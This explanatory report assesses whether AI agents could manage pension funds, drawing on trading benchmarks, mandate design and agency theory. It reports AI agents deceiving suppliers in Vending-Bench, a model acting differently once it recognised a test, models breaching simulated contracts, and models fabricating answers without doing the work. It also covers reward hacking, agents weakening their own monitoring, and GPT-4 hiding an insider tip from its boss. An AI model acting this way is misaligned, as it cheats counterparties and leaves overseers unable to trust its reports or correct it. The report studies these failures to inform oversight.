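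People did somewhat better, but not by enough to be conclusive. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week building one and made 5.1% from only 39 bets. The model's own probabilities implied a 38% chance that the strategy would lose money over the season. An AI researcher who knew nothing about betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%, but still did better than three of the five AI models.

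The losses are weak evidence about how AI would manage a pension fund. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so the average bettor was bound to lose, whereas someone who buys the whole stock market and waits has usually gained. The models' training text also probably included the season's results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, but it relied on its statistical model, as its instructions required.

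### Knowing a strategy and carrying it out

The more useful finding for a pension fund is that, as they lost money, the agents often failed to follow their own reasoning. Nearly all of them discussed the Kelly rule in writing, but in 9 of the 25 runs they used no principled method for sizing bets. In 7 runs, which may overlap with those 9, they wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but its betting program never called it. The run ended when the agent accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

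Other agents found their mistakes but didn't correct them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own strategy, each of which correctly identified why it was losing, but it kept making the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that its model rated Burnley, a newly promoted team, implausibly highly, but still bet on the model's predictions. Kimi K2.5 declared the season over six times in one run while matches were still being played. A trustee who read only these agents' written reasoning would have judged them much more favorably than their financial results justified.

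Runs in which the agent kept updating its approach lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did. Updating seemed to help, but this comparison doesn't prove that it caused the better results, since the stronger models also updated more.

Experts from betting funds wrote a list of 45 criteria for judging a strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on these criteria unaided, the best of any model, while the human specialist scored 73.1%. When Grady and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 the list, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 academic papers instead brought no improvement.

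### Which instructions agents follow

Wang's experiments give the most encouraging evidence that instructions work. Wang added a rule that GPT-5.6 Luna should keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or was falling. In all six pairs of runs, the agent held less in shares with the rule than without it, by 30.3 percentage points on average. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller with the rule. Wang concludes that these agents are more useful for carrying out somebody else's rules than for coming up with profitable ideas.

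Other studies make this look less dependable. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. In one set-up, the agents had to follow a hierarchy of hard limits and softer preferences. GPT-5.4 made 5.7% in the month but passed the check on hard limits only 68% of the time. Anybody who looked only at returns would have missed these failures. The result may differ from Wang's because of the model or the number of rules. An investment policy statement looks more like a hierarchy than a single rule about cash.

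On Barton and colleagues' second platform, the agents followed users' instructions about leverage. They mostly kept to a figure if the user named one, and they steadily raised leverage as the user turned up a "risk tolerance" slider. Users could also set how often the agent should trade with a slider, but the agents often ignored it when the written strategy called for more activity. On the first platform, the agents usually followed the slider instead. The software's designers had therefore decided, perhaps by accident, which of a user's two conflicting instructions the agents would follow.

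Asking agents to think about a danger didn't reliably make them careful. The platform's developers tried requiring agents to work out how far a price could fall before they lost their stake. Agents stated the figure in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but took positions of the same size anyway. They lost the whole stake in 5.8% of those cases, compared with 1.2% when they hadn't stated it. Barton and colleagues think stating the figure was a sign of an aggressive strategy, not the cause of the losses. They recommend putting limits in the software that sends the orders, so that an agent's reasoning can't override them.

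An agent that managed money for decades would also have to learn from experience. Zhao and colleagues gave some agents a memory that lasted between decisions. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times in the month but saved only one lesson. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 93, many of them good, but made the worst use of them. Four of the five models had smaller losses from peak to trough with a memory than without one, and Grok 4.20's loss was 3.3 points smaller. Qwen3-Max, however, earned 6.5 points less with a memory. Each comparison is between single accounts over thirty days, so most of these differences could be luck.

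### What a fortnight of leveraged trading can show

The best-known contest between AI traders was much shorter. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures for just over two weeks. Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%.

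Leverage makes results this large easy to get. Suppose a cryptocurrency has a yearly volatility of 50%. Its typical move over two weeks is about 10%, which becomes 50% for an account with fivefold leverage. Leverage magnifies the effects of skill and luck equally, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be an excellent record over a career, has about a 58% chance of being ahead after two weeks, compared with 50% for someone with no skill. The best of six unskilled traders would usually have a good result.

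Zhao and colleagues' month of trading shows how unstable such rankings are. Pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times in each set-up that added a feature, such as memory or extra tools. Grok 4.20 made the most money in the set-up that gave agents a large collection of tools, even though it used them worst.

A bad fortnight is equally weak evidence that an AI system couldn't manage a pension fund. A trader with fivefold leverage can lose everything in a day, even if their ten-year forecast is right. A pension fund that owns shares outright can wait for prices to recover. The contest doesn't test whether an agent would wait, or whether it could match assets to pensions due in 2055. GPT-5's loss does show that an agent with access to leverage can lose most of an account quickly, which is a good reason not to give agents that access.

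### Funds that say AI makes their decisions

AI-run funds open to the public have much longer records than any of these tests, and auditors check their accounts. One of the oldest is the AI Powered Equity ETF, an American fund that opened in October 2017 and picks shares using a model that originally ran on IBM's Watson. By the end of 2024, it had returned far less than an S&P 500 index fund.

That record is discouraging, but one fund's results over seven years aren't enough to show that AI picks shares badly. The fund's technology also predates today's language-model agents. An audit can confirm what a fund owned and earned, but not how much of each decision came from the model and how much from the people who built it, adjusted it and placed the orders.

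The results of funds that use AI only for research can't show whether AI could be trusted to manage capital either. Norway's wealth fund uses AI every day, but people make its investment decisions, so neither a good year nor a bad one is evidence about AI's own judgement. Its results can show whether AI helps a competent organisation, but the fund hasn't tested letting AI make the decisions.

### Running a business for a year

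Recent models have improved most visibly at sustaining long tasks. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026. Andon Labs added three more models that month in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

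| Developer | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's Opus models made no clear progress. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's summary of the test, a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times the best AI score, though that figure is Andon Labs' estimate and not the result of a person playing the game. Even so, an agent that turns $500 into $15,000 over a simulated year has evidently kept track of its task, unlike several agents in KellyBench that forgot what they were doing halfway through. This is progress on an ability that any long delegation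 would require.

The test still leaves out most of what makes pension investment hard. A vending machine's owner learns within days whether a price was too high and can change it the next morning, but someone who puts too much of a pension fund into property may not discover the mistake for ten years. An agent could become very good at running a vending machine without getting any practice at decisions whose results take years to appear.

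Some of the agents also did things that no pension fund could permit. Andon Labs found that all three of the models it added in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A score based only on the final balance rewards such behaviour when it is profitable.

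Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the same test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that described it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it took this for a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its score is a poor guide to how it would run a real business or fund, and could be too high or too low.

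Andon Labs has since begun a test that leaves less room for that suspicion. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and run them in the real world, competing to make the most profit. In early December 2026, eight of the ventures listed there had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs had the largest loss, $503, after two sales. New businesses often lose money at first, and these have not been open long enough for anyone to tell whether the losses reflect a slow start or a bad idea.

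## Writing the mandate: liabilities, risk limits and degrees of autonomy

Most tests of AI investors score them on how much money they end up with, but a pension fund's aim is to pay particular sums to particular people on particular dates. Whoever hands the fund's decisions to an AI system has to state that aim explicitly.

### Why "maximise return" is the wrong instruction

A manager who took "maximise return" literally would borrow as much as possible and buy whatever has the highest expected return. Adding "at an acceptable risk" helps but still leaves out the fund's liabilities, which are the pensions it has promised.

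Suppose a fund owes a single payment of €180.6 million in twenty years. At an interest rate of 3%, it would need €100 million today to make that payment, so €100 million is the present value of the promise. The fund has €100 million, so its funding ratio is 1. Then interest rates fall to 2%. Money set aside now will grow more slowly, so the same promise requires €121.5 million. If the fund's investments have gained 10% in the meantime, it has €110 million and a funding ratio of about 0.91, which leaves it about 9% short despite the strong return.

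This happened to ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants, in 2014. The figures come from ABP's *Jaarverslag 2015*, its annual report.

| | End of 2013 | End of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | €299.9 billion | €343.8 billion |
| Value of promised pensions | €283.1 billion | €340.1 billion |
| Interest rate used to value them | 2.75% | 1.85% |
| Funding ratio | 105.9% | 101.1% |

ABP earned 14.5% that year. PME, the fund for Dutch engineering workers, earned 17.8%, and its chairman complained that this wasn't enough, according to DutchNews.nl (2015). The opposite happened in July 2026 to the 100 largest corporate pension plans in America, which lost 1.55% on their investments but saw their combined funding ratio rise from 109.5% to 112.1% because interest rates went up, as Milliman's *Pension Funding Index August 2026* (2026) reports. An AI system judged on return would have been rated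 well for ABP's year and badly for that July.

A fund can protect itself by hedging, which means holding bonds or similar contracts whose value moves with its liabilities. In the example, a government bond that pays €180.6 million in twenty years would also have risen to €121.5 million. If rates had risen to 4%, the bond would have lost about 18%, but the funding ratio would still have been 1. The safest manager for this fund can therefore report large losses. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, ABP's partial hedge contributed 3.9 percentage points of its 14.5% return. Without that contribution, ABP's funding ratio would have ended the year a little below 98%. IPE also reported that the Dutch road transport fund, which hedged 85% of its interest-rate risk, returned 27.6% in the same year. The size of its hedge, rather than better investing, probably explains much of the difference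 from ABP.

Telling the AI to maximise the funding ratio would also be a mistake, because the same ten-point change can matter far more when the ratio is low. A fund gains little by going from 1.3 to 1.4, but it may have to cut pensions if it falls from 1.0 to 0.9. When ABP's board reviewed its policy in 2015, its main criterion was the pensions members would get over the long term, and its second was to keep the number of cuts to a minimum. These can conflict, because the investments likely to pay for higher pensions also make a cut more likely.

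### Whose interests the mandate serves

A mandate also has to settle who gains when members' interests differ. ABP had about 1.1 million working members and 830,000 pensioners at the end of 2015, when its funding ratio had fallen to 97.2% and its board was warning of possible cuts. Cutting pensions would hurt retired people, who could hardly go back to work, while paying them in full would leave less for younger members. The board wrote that young and old were equally dear to it, but that statement is too vague for a portfolio optimiser to use.

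The employer's interests can also differ from the members'. Where an employer guarantees the pensions, extra investment returns mostly benefit the employer, which can then contribute less. Members bear the loss if the investments fail and the employer goes bankrupt, so an employer in trouble has a reason to prefer riskier investments than its workers would. In a related dispute at ABP, the government, employers and unions had agreed that the fund should not charge a supplement on top of the normal contribution. But the board charged one of one percentage point from April 2016, so that everyone involved with the fund would share in its recovery.

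Some members also care how the fund makes its money. ABP's members had asked for responsible investing, and the board set a target of cutting the carbon footprint of its shares by 25% between 2016 and 2020. It also planned to invest an extra €1 billion in education, communications and infrastructure, preferably in the Netherlands. Its policy was to integrate these aims fully with earning a return. This works until the aims conflict, when somebody has to decide how much of their pensions members would give up for a lower footprint.

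An AI system could help with all of these conflicts by calculating how each policy would affect a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old. ABP's board had such calculations made in 2015 and concluded that its policy treated no generation unfairly. But the calculations can't define what counts as unfair. If trustees leave that definition out of the mandate, the system will still balance the generations' interests in some way that nobody chose.

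### Contracts with gaps

Even careful trustees can't write a mandate that covers everything. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side should do in every possible circumstance, and real contracts almost never are. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. People can't foresee every event, drafting terms for unlikely ones takes time and money, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Sometimes the two sides leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, which is sensible in a mandate meant to last forty years.

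Human managers fill these gaps without much trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when one is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Law and shared norms add implied terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

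A pension mandate leaves out many things that trustees care about. Suppose it permits the fund to buy office buildings, and the employer, which is short of cash, offers to sell the fund its headquarters at what looks like a fair price. The purchase is within every limit in the mandate. A human manager would probably call the trustees anyway, because using workers' pensions to prop up their employer feels wrong.

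Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward given to an AI system is a contract of the same kind, with gaps for the same reasons. They don't think designers can fix this by programming in a list of norms, because norms vary too much. It may be fine for a robot to break a vase in its path if the boxes it is carrying hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred. Like people, the system would need to predict what the community around it would condemn, and weigh that against an action when choosing what to do.

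### How much language models have absorbed

The argument dates from 2018 and concerned AI systems that learned mostly from numerical rewards. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of text about what people approve and disapprove of. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, accepts that models pick up many signals about norms this way but still treats training a model as an incomplete contract.

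AI models predict social norms well, at least for everyday American manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts were, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were closer to that average than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since they were asked to guess the average while people gave their own ratings. The models also tended to make the same mistakes.

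They do much worse at telling one society's norms from another's. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with surveys from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. When the question didn't name a society, three of the four gave answers that most resembled their own estimates for the United States. Nobody has run the same test on the norms of pension trustees. But if the pattern carries over, a system managing pensions for Dutch teachers might fill the gaps in its mandate with norms closer to American ones, and give explanations that sound sensible.

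The bigger doubt is about the second ability, giving weight to a norm when breaking it is profitable. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out simulated supply contracts and told them to maximise their own side's gain. Their partners kept to the contract as long as the models did, but the models still broke it in between 16% and 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, although these models can surely recognise that people are supposed to pay their bills.

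The experiment is a little unfair because the models were told to maximise and faced no lasting consequences, and it had no human comparison group. Encouragingly, forbidding such breaches, or telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The lesson for trustees is to avoid the word "maximise" and to write down even norms that seem obvious.

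Even a detailed mandate will miss cases that nobody thought of. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask when AI systems should fill such gaps themselves and when they should defer to people. Pension funds are well placed to require deference, because few of their large decisions have to be made within the hour. A mandate could require the system to stop and ask whenever a transaction involves the employer, a trustee or a type of asset the fund has never held. This rule works only if the system recognises that it has reached a gap, and trustees can list only the kinds of gap they can imagine.

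### A policy statement for 44 agents

The 44-agent system of Ang and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to govern AI with an investment policy statement. Its agents work through six steps.

1. A macro agent scores growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions, and classifies the economy as in expansion, late in the cycle, in recession or in recovery.
2. One agent for each asset class estimates its return and volatility and writes a memo in support.
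3. A covariance agent estimates how the asset classes move together.
4. Nineteen agents each build a portfolio by a standard method, from simple equal weights to full optimisation. A twentieth searches the research literature for a method that the others don't use. The last, the "adversarial diversifier", builds a portfolio as different as possible from the rest while keeping a reasonable Sharpe ratio.
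5. A risk agent reports on every proposal. Each of the 21 portfolio agents then reviews two others, one that uses a similar approach and one that doesn't, which makes 42 reviews. They vote by awarding five points to their first choice, down to one for their fifth, and taking two points from the proposal they like least. The final ranking gives the votes a weight of 40% and numerical measures 60%, and the top five agents revise their proposals.
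6. A chief investment officer agent chooses among seven ways of combining the proposals and explains its choice in the board memo.

In the March 2026 run, the macro agent classified the economy as late-cycle, with a risk of stagflation. Maximum diversification came first in the vote, but the final agent gave it only 3.1% of the weight. The largest weight, 11.1%, went to holding assets in proportion to their market value, which had come 19th. Ang and colleagues defend this as intentional, since the vote serves to screen proposals and bring out disagreement. The final agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21 because it rated the return forecasts as unreliable. That is a reasonable policy, but the vote had little influence on the weights, and a trustee who read only the ranking would have misjudged what the fund was about to buy.

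The result was 44.9% in shares, 41.7% in bonds, 8.1% in cash and the rest in gold, commodities and listed property. The policy statement set hard limits, which the agents were not allowed to breach, and soft limits, which they could miss if they thought this served the fund's overall objective. They had to report any such miss in the memo.

| Policy statement | Type | March 2026 portfolio |
|---|---|---|
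| Only 18 listed, easily traded asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Expected tracking error of at most 6% against a 60/40 mix | Hard | 2.41% |
| Return of 3 to 4 points above inflation | Soft | 6.87% before inflation |
| Volatility of 8% to 12% | Soft | 7.54% |
| Largest fall from a peak of 25% | Soft | 25.6% |

The last figure comes from simulating the same fixed portfolio from 1996 to 2026. A 60/40 mix would have fallen 34.3%. Ang and colleagues, who founded the company behind the system, don't present the smaller fall as outperformance, since a portfolio with fewer shares naturally falls less.

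The statement doesn't mention liabilities. It measures risk by how much the value of the assets moves, which makes cash the safest holding. For the fund in the first example, which owes money in twenty years, cash would be risky because it gains nothing when falling interest rates increase the liabilities. The same agents could presumably work with a target for the funding ratio, but Ang and colleagues haven't shown this.

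### What the misses show about soft limits

Both misses are tiny, and no sensible committee would reject the portfolio over them, but they point in opposite directions. Volatility was below its band, so the portfolio took too little risk by one measure, while the simulated fall exceeded its limit, so it took too much by the other. Scaling up the risky holdings to reach 8% volatility would have deepened the fall to about 27%. A different portfolio might have satisfied both limits, but for this one they conflict. The policy statement doesn't rank them, so the agents had to choose between them, as a human manager would have, and they chose caution.

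The fund's most important decision, how much to hold in shares and bonds, also depends on soft limits, which the agents may miss if they give reasons. Suppose the yearly gap between share and bond returns has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Moving 15 points of the portfolio from shares to bonds then creates a tracking error of 2.4%, almost exactly what the March portfolio had. By the same arithmetic, the hard limit of 6% on tracking error would allow the system to hold anything from 22.5% to 97.5% in shares, so only the soft limits keep it from either extreme.

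A language model can always give reasons for breaching a soft limit. If the committee accepts a simulated fall of 25.6% this time, and 26.5% with an equally good memo next time, nobody can say what the limit is. One remedy is to set a hard limit some distance beyond each soft one, for example at 30% for the simulated fall. Another is to count the breaches. Volatility below the band for one quarter reflects a judgement about the economy, but twelve such quarters in a row would amount to a new investment policy that no trustee had voted for.

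Some hard limits can fail because they depend on forecasts. Expected tracking error, for example, is calculated from estimates of how assets move together, and one of the agents in this system produces those estimates. If that agent underestimates the risk, the portfolio can pass the check even though its true risk exceeds the limit. A cap on the percentage held in shares doesn't depend on a forecast, and ordinary software outside the system can enforce it.

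### Widening the limits in stages

Ang and colleagues point out that the policy statement can give the same system more or less autonomy. Adding minimum holdings or lowering the tracking-error limit makes it more like a supervised tool. Under the 16-point assumption above, the 1.25% limit in the Norwegian fund's mandate would keep the share allocation of a 60/40 portfolio between 52% and 68%. Trustees can also decide whether the system needs approval before it trades. A system with wide limits that needs approval may be safer than one with moderate limits that doesn't, provided that someone reads its requests.

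The design also needs to limit the autonomy of a "meta agent", which compares old forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. It can't change the policy statement, and people must approve any change above a set size. But as the CFA Institute's July critique warns, small changes to a model's instructions sometimes change its behaviour greatly, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs approval.

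The obvious way to introduce such a system is to start with a little money and add more if it does well. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but good returns are a bad reason to move to the next stage, because even a system with no skill has a one in four chance of beating its benchmark two years in a row. Suppose a fund gives a system €100 million in the first year, €500 million in the second and €2 billion in the third. The system beats its benchmark by 3 percentage points in each of the first two years and trails by 3 in the third. It is ahead by an average of one point a year, but relative to the benchmark the fund has gained €18 million and lost €60 million.

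Conduct is a better test because evidence about it accumulates faster. If a system makes 300 independent decisions without breaching a hard limit, trustees can be about 95% confident that its breach rate is below 1% under similar conditions. GPT-5.4, which met its hard limits only 68% of the time in the trading test by Zhao and colleagues, would fail within days. But the test covers only conditions the system has met, so a clean record from a calm year is little evidence of how it would behave in a crash.

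Limits also tend to loosen over time. The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) uses the term "governance drift" for what happens when managers widen a limit because the system keeps reaching it, and never tighten it again. People can cause the same problem with older software. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma paid $90 million to settle regulators' charges, after a researcher had changed its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Trustees could put an expiry date on every increase, so that the old limit returns unless they vote to keep the new one.

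### What switching off can't undo

All of this assumes that trustees can take the money back. They can do so with listed shares and bonds, usually within days, but they can't recover gains already missed, such as those Wang's cautious agents missed in the replay of 2020.

Private assets are different because an investor in a private equity or infrastructure fund commits money at the start and hands it over in instalments over several years, as the fund's manager finds things to buy. Suppose an AI system commits €200 million to such funds in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the managers have asked for €250 million by the end of 2029. If the trustees then switch the system off, they still owe the remaining €350 million whenever the managers ask for it, and the last of the investments may not pay out until 2041. An investor that refuses to pay can lose part of what it has already put in. It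 can sell the commitments, but often at a discount, which tends to be largest in a crisis, when the investor most needs the cash.

A pilot scheme that appears to involve €250 million can therefore involve €600 million, so a mandate has to cap the amount committed as well as the amount invested. Ang and colleagues' system avoids the problem because all 18 of its asset classes trade on an exchange. Many large pension funds couldn't use it as it stands, because they hold a lot of private equity and property. They could let an AI system search for and recommend private funds but require a person to sign each commitment. Even a large fund makes few of these decade-long commitments in a year, so signing them would take very little time.

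## Agency problems with human managers and with AI

A cap on shares or a required signature limits what a manager can do with a pension fund's money, but the manager still makes decisions within those limits. The manager usually knows more than the trustees and may want something different from what the members want. Economists call a loss that arises this way an agency problem. Their theories are about human managers, but little in them depends on the manager being human.

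### Hidden effort and hidden information

If a fund returns 6%, its trustees can't tell from that figure whether the manager spent the year studying companies or just copied the index. They also can't see what the manager knows, including how skilled the manager is and what the research found.

In 1985, Sudipto Bhattacharya and Paul Pfleiderer proposed a contract to address hidden information. The manager reports a forecast and loses pay in proportion to the square of its error. The manager therefore does best by reporting what they expect, for the same reason that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

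Hidden effort is harder to deal with. Neal Stoughton showed in 1993 that giving the manager a share of the fund's gains and losses produces too little effort. Suppose a manager with a 1% share puts €100 million of the fund into her best idea, which gives her a personal exposure of €1 million. If the trustees raise her share to 2%, she can cut the position to €50 million and keep the same personal exposure, so she has no more reason than before to check whether the idea is any good.

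Hedge funds mostly use a cruder contract. They charge a fixed percentage of assets plus a bonus, commonly 20% of the gains, but don't share the losses. Suppose a fund has €100 million and the manager can choose between a safe return of 5% and an even chance of gaining 40% or losing 30%. Both choices return 5% on average. The safe one pays the manager a bonus of €1 million. The gamble pays either €8 million or nothing, which averages €4 million, but it reduces the investors' average gain after the bonus from €4 million to €1 million.

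Managers seem to take more risk when short-term incentives encourage it. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting describes US Treasury research in which the hedge funds that did worst in the first half of a year took considerably more risk in the second. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2025) found a milder pattern among mutual funds that charge performance fees. Funds with stronger short-term incentives took more risk relative to the benchmark, but the prospect of future fees reduced this effect.

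### How to fake skill

A manager can also use risk to look skilled. Suppose a strategy beats its benchmark by 1 percentage point in 49 years out of 50 and trails it by 49 points in the other. It adds nothing on average, because the one loss cancels the 49 gains. But it has an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of getting through ten years without the loss, and a 45% chance of getting through forty. Until the loss occurs, the strategy beats the benchmark by the same amount every year, so its measured tracking error is zero and its information ratio is infinite, although its true tracking error is 7 points.

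Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that an unskilled manager can copy any winning record this way, without knowing how the skilled manager produced it. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. The manager puts the whole fund into the benchmark.
2. The manager sells options that pay out if the market falls below some level by a certain date, and invests the proceeds in the benchmark too.
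3. If the market stays above that level, the fund finishes ahead by whatever margin the manager chose.
4. If it doesn't, the fund loses everything.

At fair prices, the gains have to balance the risk of ruin. If a fund beats the benchmark by 10% in each year it survives, its chance of surviving a given year is about 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, and its chance of surviving ten years in a row is 39%. On a $100 million fund with a 2% yearly fee and a 20% bonus, a manager taking this risk would collect more than $40 million over the decade on average. A manager who really could beat the benchmark by 10% every year would collect a little over $80 million.

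The usual changes to the contract don't solve this. Some funds pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but the faker's fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses. Postponing the bonus for ten years helps somewhat, but the faker would still get about $17 million on average, because the fund has a 39% chance of surviving and the bonus would then be about $43 million. (Foster and Young give $43 million as the average, but the manager gets that much only if the fund survives.) Making managers invest alongside their clients doesn't deter fakers either, since their own stake breaks even on average and they still collect the fees.

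Penalties for poor performance fail because any deposit large enough to keep out fakers who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose a skilled manager can double money relative to the benchmark over the life of the contract, and the contract requires a deposit of €10 million, which the manager forfeits if the fund does badly. The skilled manager could have doubled that €10 million privately, so the fee has to exceed €10 million to make the contract worthwhile. A faker has an even chance of earning the fee or losing the deposit, and so also profits on average whenever the fee exceeds €10 million.

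In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that postponed or returnable bonuses won't stop managers from gaming performance fees unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about contracts. In *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (2015), they propose long-term contracts that move the manager's payment dates according to cumulative performance.

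A pension fund that runs its own AI system can see every position, so it could forbid the system to sell options. But less obvious investments can also carry a hidden risk of rare losses. For example, a portfolio of loans to weak companies pays a steady extra return until many of the companies default together.

Foster and Young point out that investors lose just as much to an honest manager who has mistaken luck for skill as to one who deceives them deliberately. A developer who picks software by its results can make the same mistake. Suppose a developer tests 100 trading systems and 50 of them happen to use the strategy that loses 49% once in fifty years. After ten years, about 41 of those 50 would have perfect records, and they would probably fill the top of any ranking by information ratio. *Trade-R1* (2026), which describes a method for training financial models, warns that training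 on realised profit alone can teach a model to exploit volatility without learning to reason well.

### What changes when the manager has no salary

Some agency problems seem to disappear when the manager is software. A human manager who buys a cheap, unpopular asset that may take five years to recover could be fired in year two, and so has a reason to prefer assets that will look good by the end of the year. An AI system has no job or bonus to lose, so it could in principle hold the asset for as long as the mandate allows.

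The company that supplies the AI system still needs to earn fees and keep clients. If clients leave after a bad year, the company has a reason to choose models and settings that avoid bad years, even if this lowers returns over decades. The provider then has an incentive similar to the one that career concerns give a human manager. A fund that runs a publicly available model on its own computers avoids most of this problem, although its staff may still have career concerns of their own.

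*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found something very like the problem of hidden effort in AI models, even though software doesn't get bored. On 97 tasks, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work in roughly one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half. Mostly they fabricated a figure that matched the correct answer but appeared in nothing they had read or calculated. The researchers reviewed every such verdict for Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and confirmed them all. A trustee who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed the problem.

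### Scoring well on the wrong measure

Managers concentrate on what is measured, and this agency problem carries over to AI more completely than any other. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1991 for workers with several tasks. If a pension fund pays a manager for this year's return but cannot measure how well the portfolio would survive a crash, a larger bonus shifts effort away from preparing for a crash, so weak incentives can be better than strong ones.

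AI researchers call the equivalent problem reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a case of Holmström and Milgrom's problem. It argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation, and that it gets worse as agents gain more tools. The first claim seems right for pensions, since no score can cover everything members care about over forty years. But it applies equally to human managers, and it doesn't show how large the distortion is in any particular system.

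Training can greatly affect how often a model exploits flaws in its tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 exploited such flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by further training on rewards, did so in 13.9%. This is one family of models on one set of tasks, and the survey warns against pooling such rates across studies because they cover quite different behaviour. Telling a model not to cheat may not prevent it, either. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), models sometimes break such instructions while citing them in their written reasoning.

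### Aims nobody chose

Reward hacking raises the question of what aim an AI system learns. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well. They don't write an aim into the weights, and several aims may fit the same scores. Suppose a developer trains an investing agent on people's grades of its quarterly reports. An agent that aims to get members paid and one that aims to get good grades would write the same report in nearly every quarter. Their reports would differ when an honest one would be embarrassing. Trustees can't be certain of a human manager's aims either, but they have long experience of what people tend to want.

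Testing would normally be the way to find out, but a system may behave differently when it detects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it ran its simulated vending machine. A clean record of 300 decisions would then show only how the system acts when it thinks somebody is checking. People also behave differently when they know they are being checked, but trustees can watch a human manager at work for years, while developers may do most of their checking in simulations that a capable model can recognise. Oversight can also fail in live operation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

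### The insider-trading experiment and its successors

In the best-known experiment on dishonesty in an AI investor, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager at a fictional firm. A simulated colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. In many runs GPT-4 traded on the tip, which would be illegal, and then left the tip out of its report to its boss, though nobody had told it to lie. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment matters mainly because other researchers keep reusing it.

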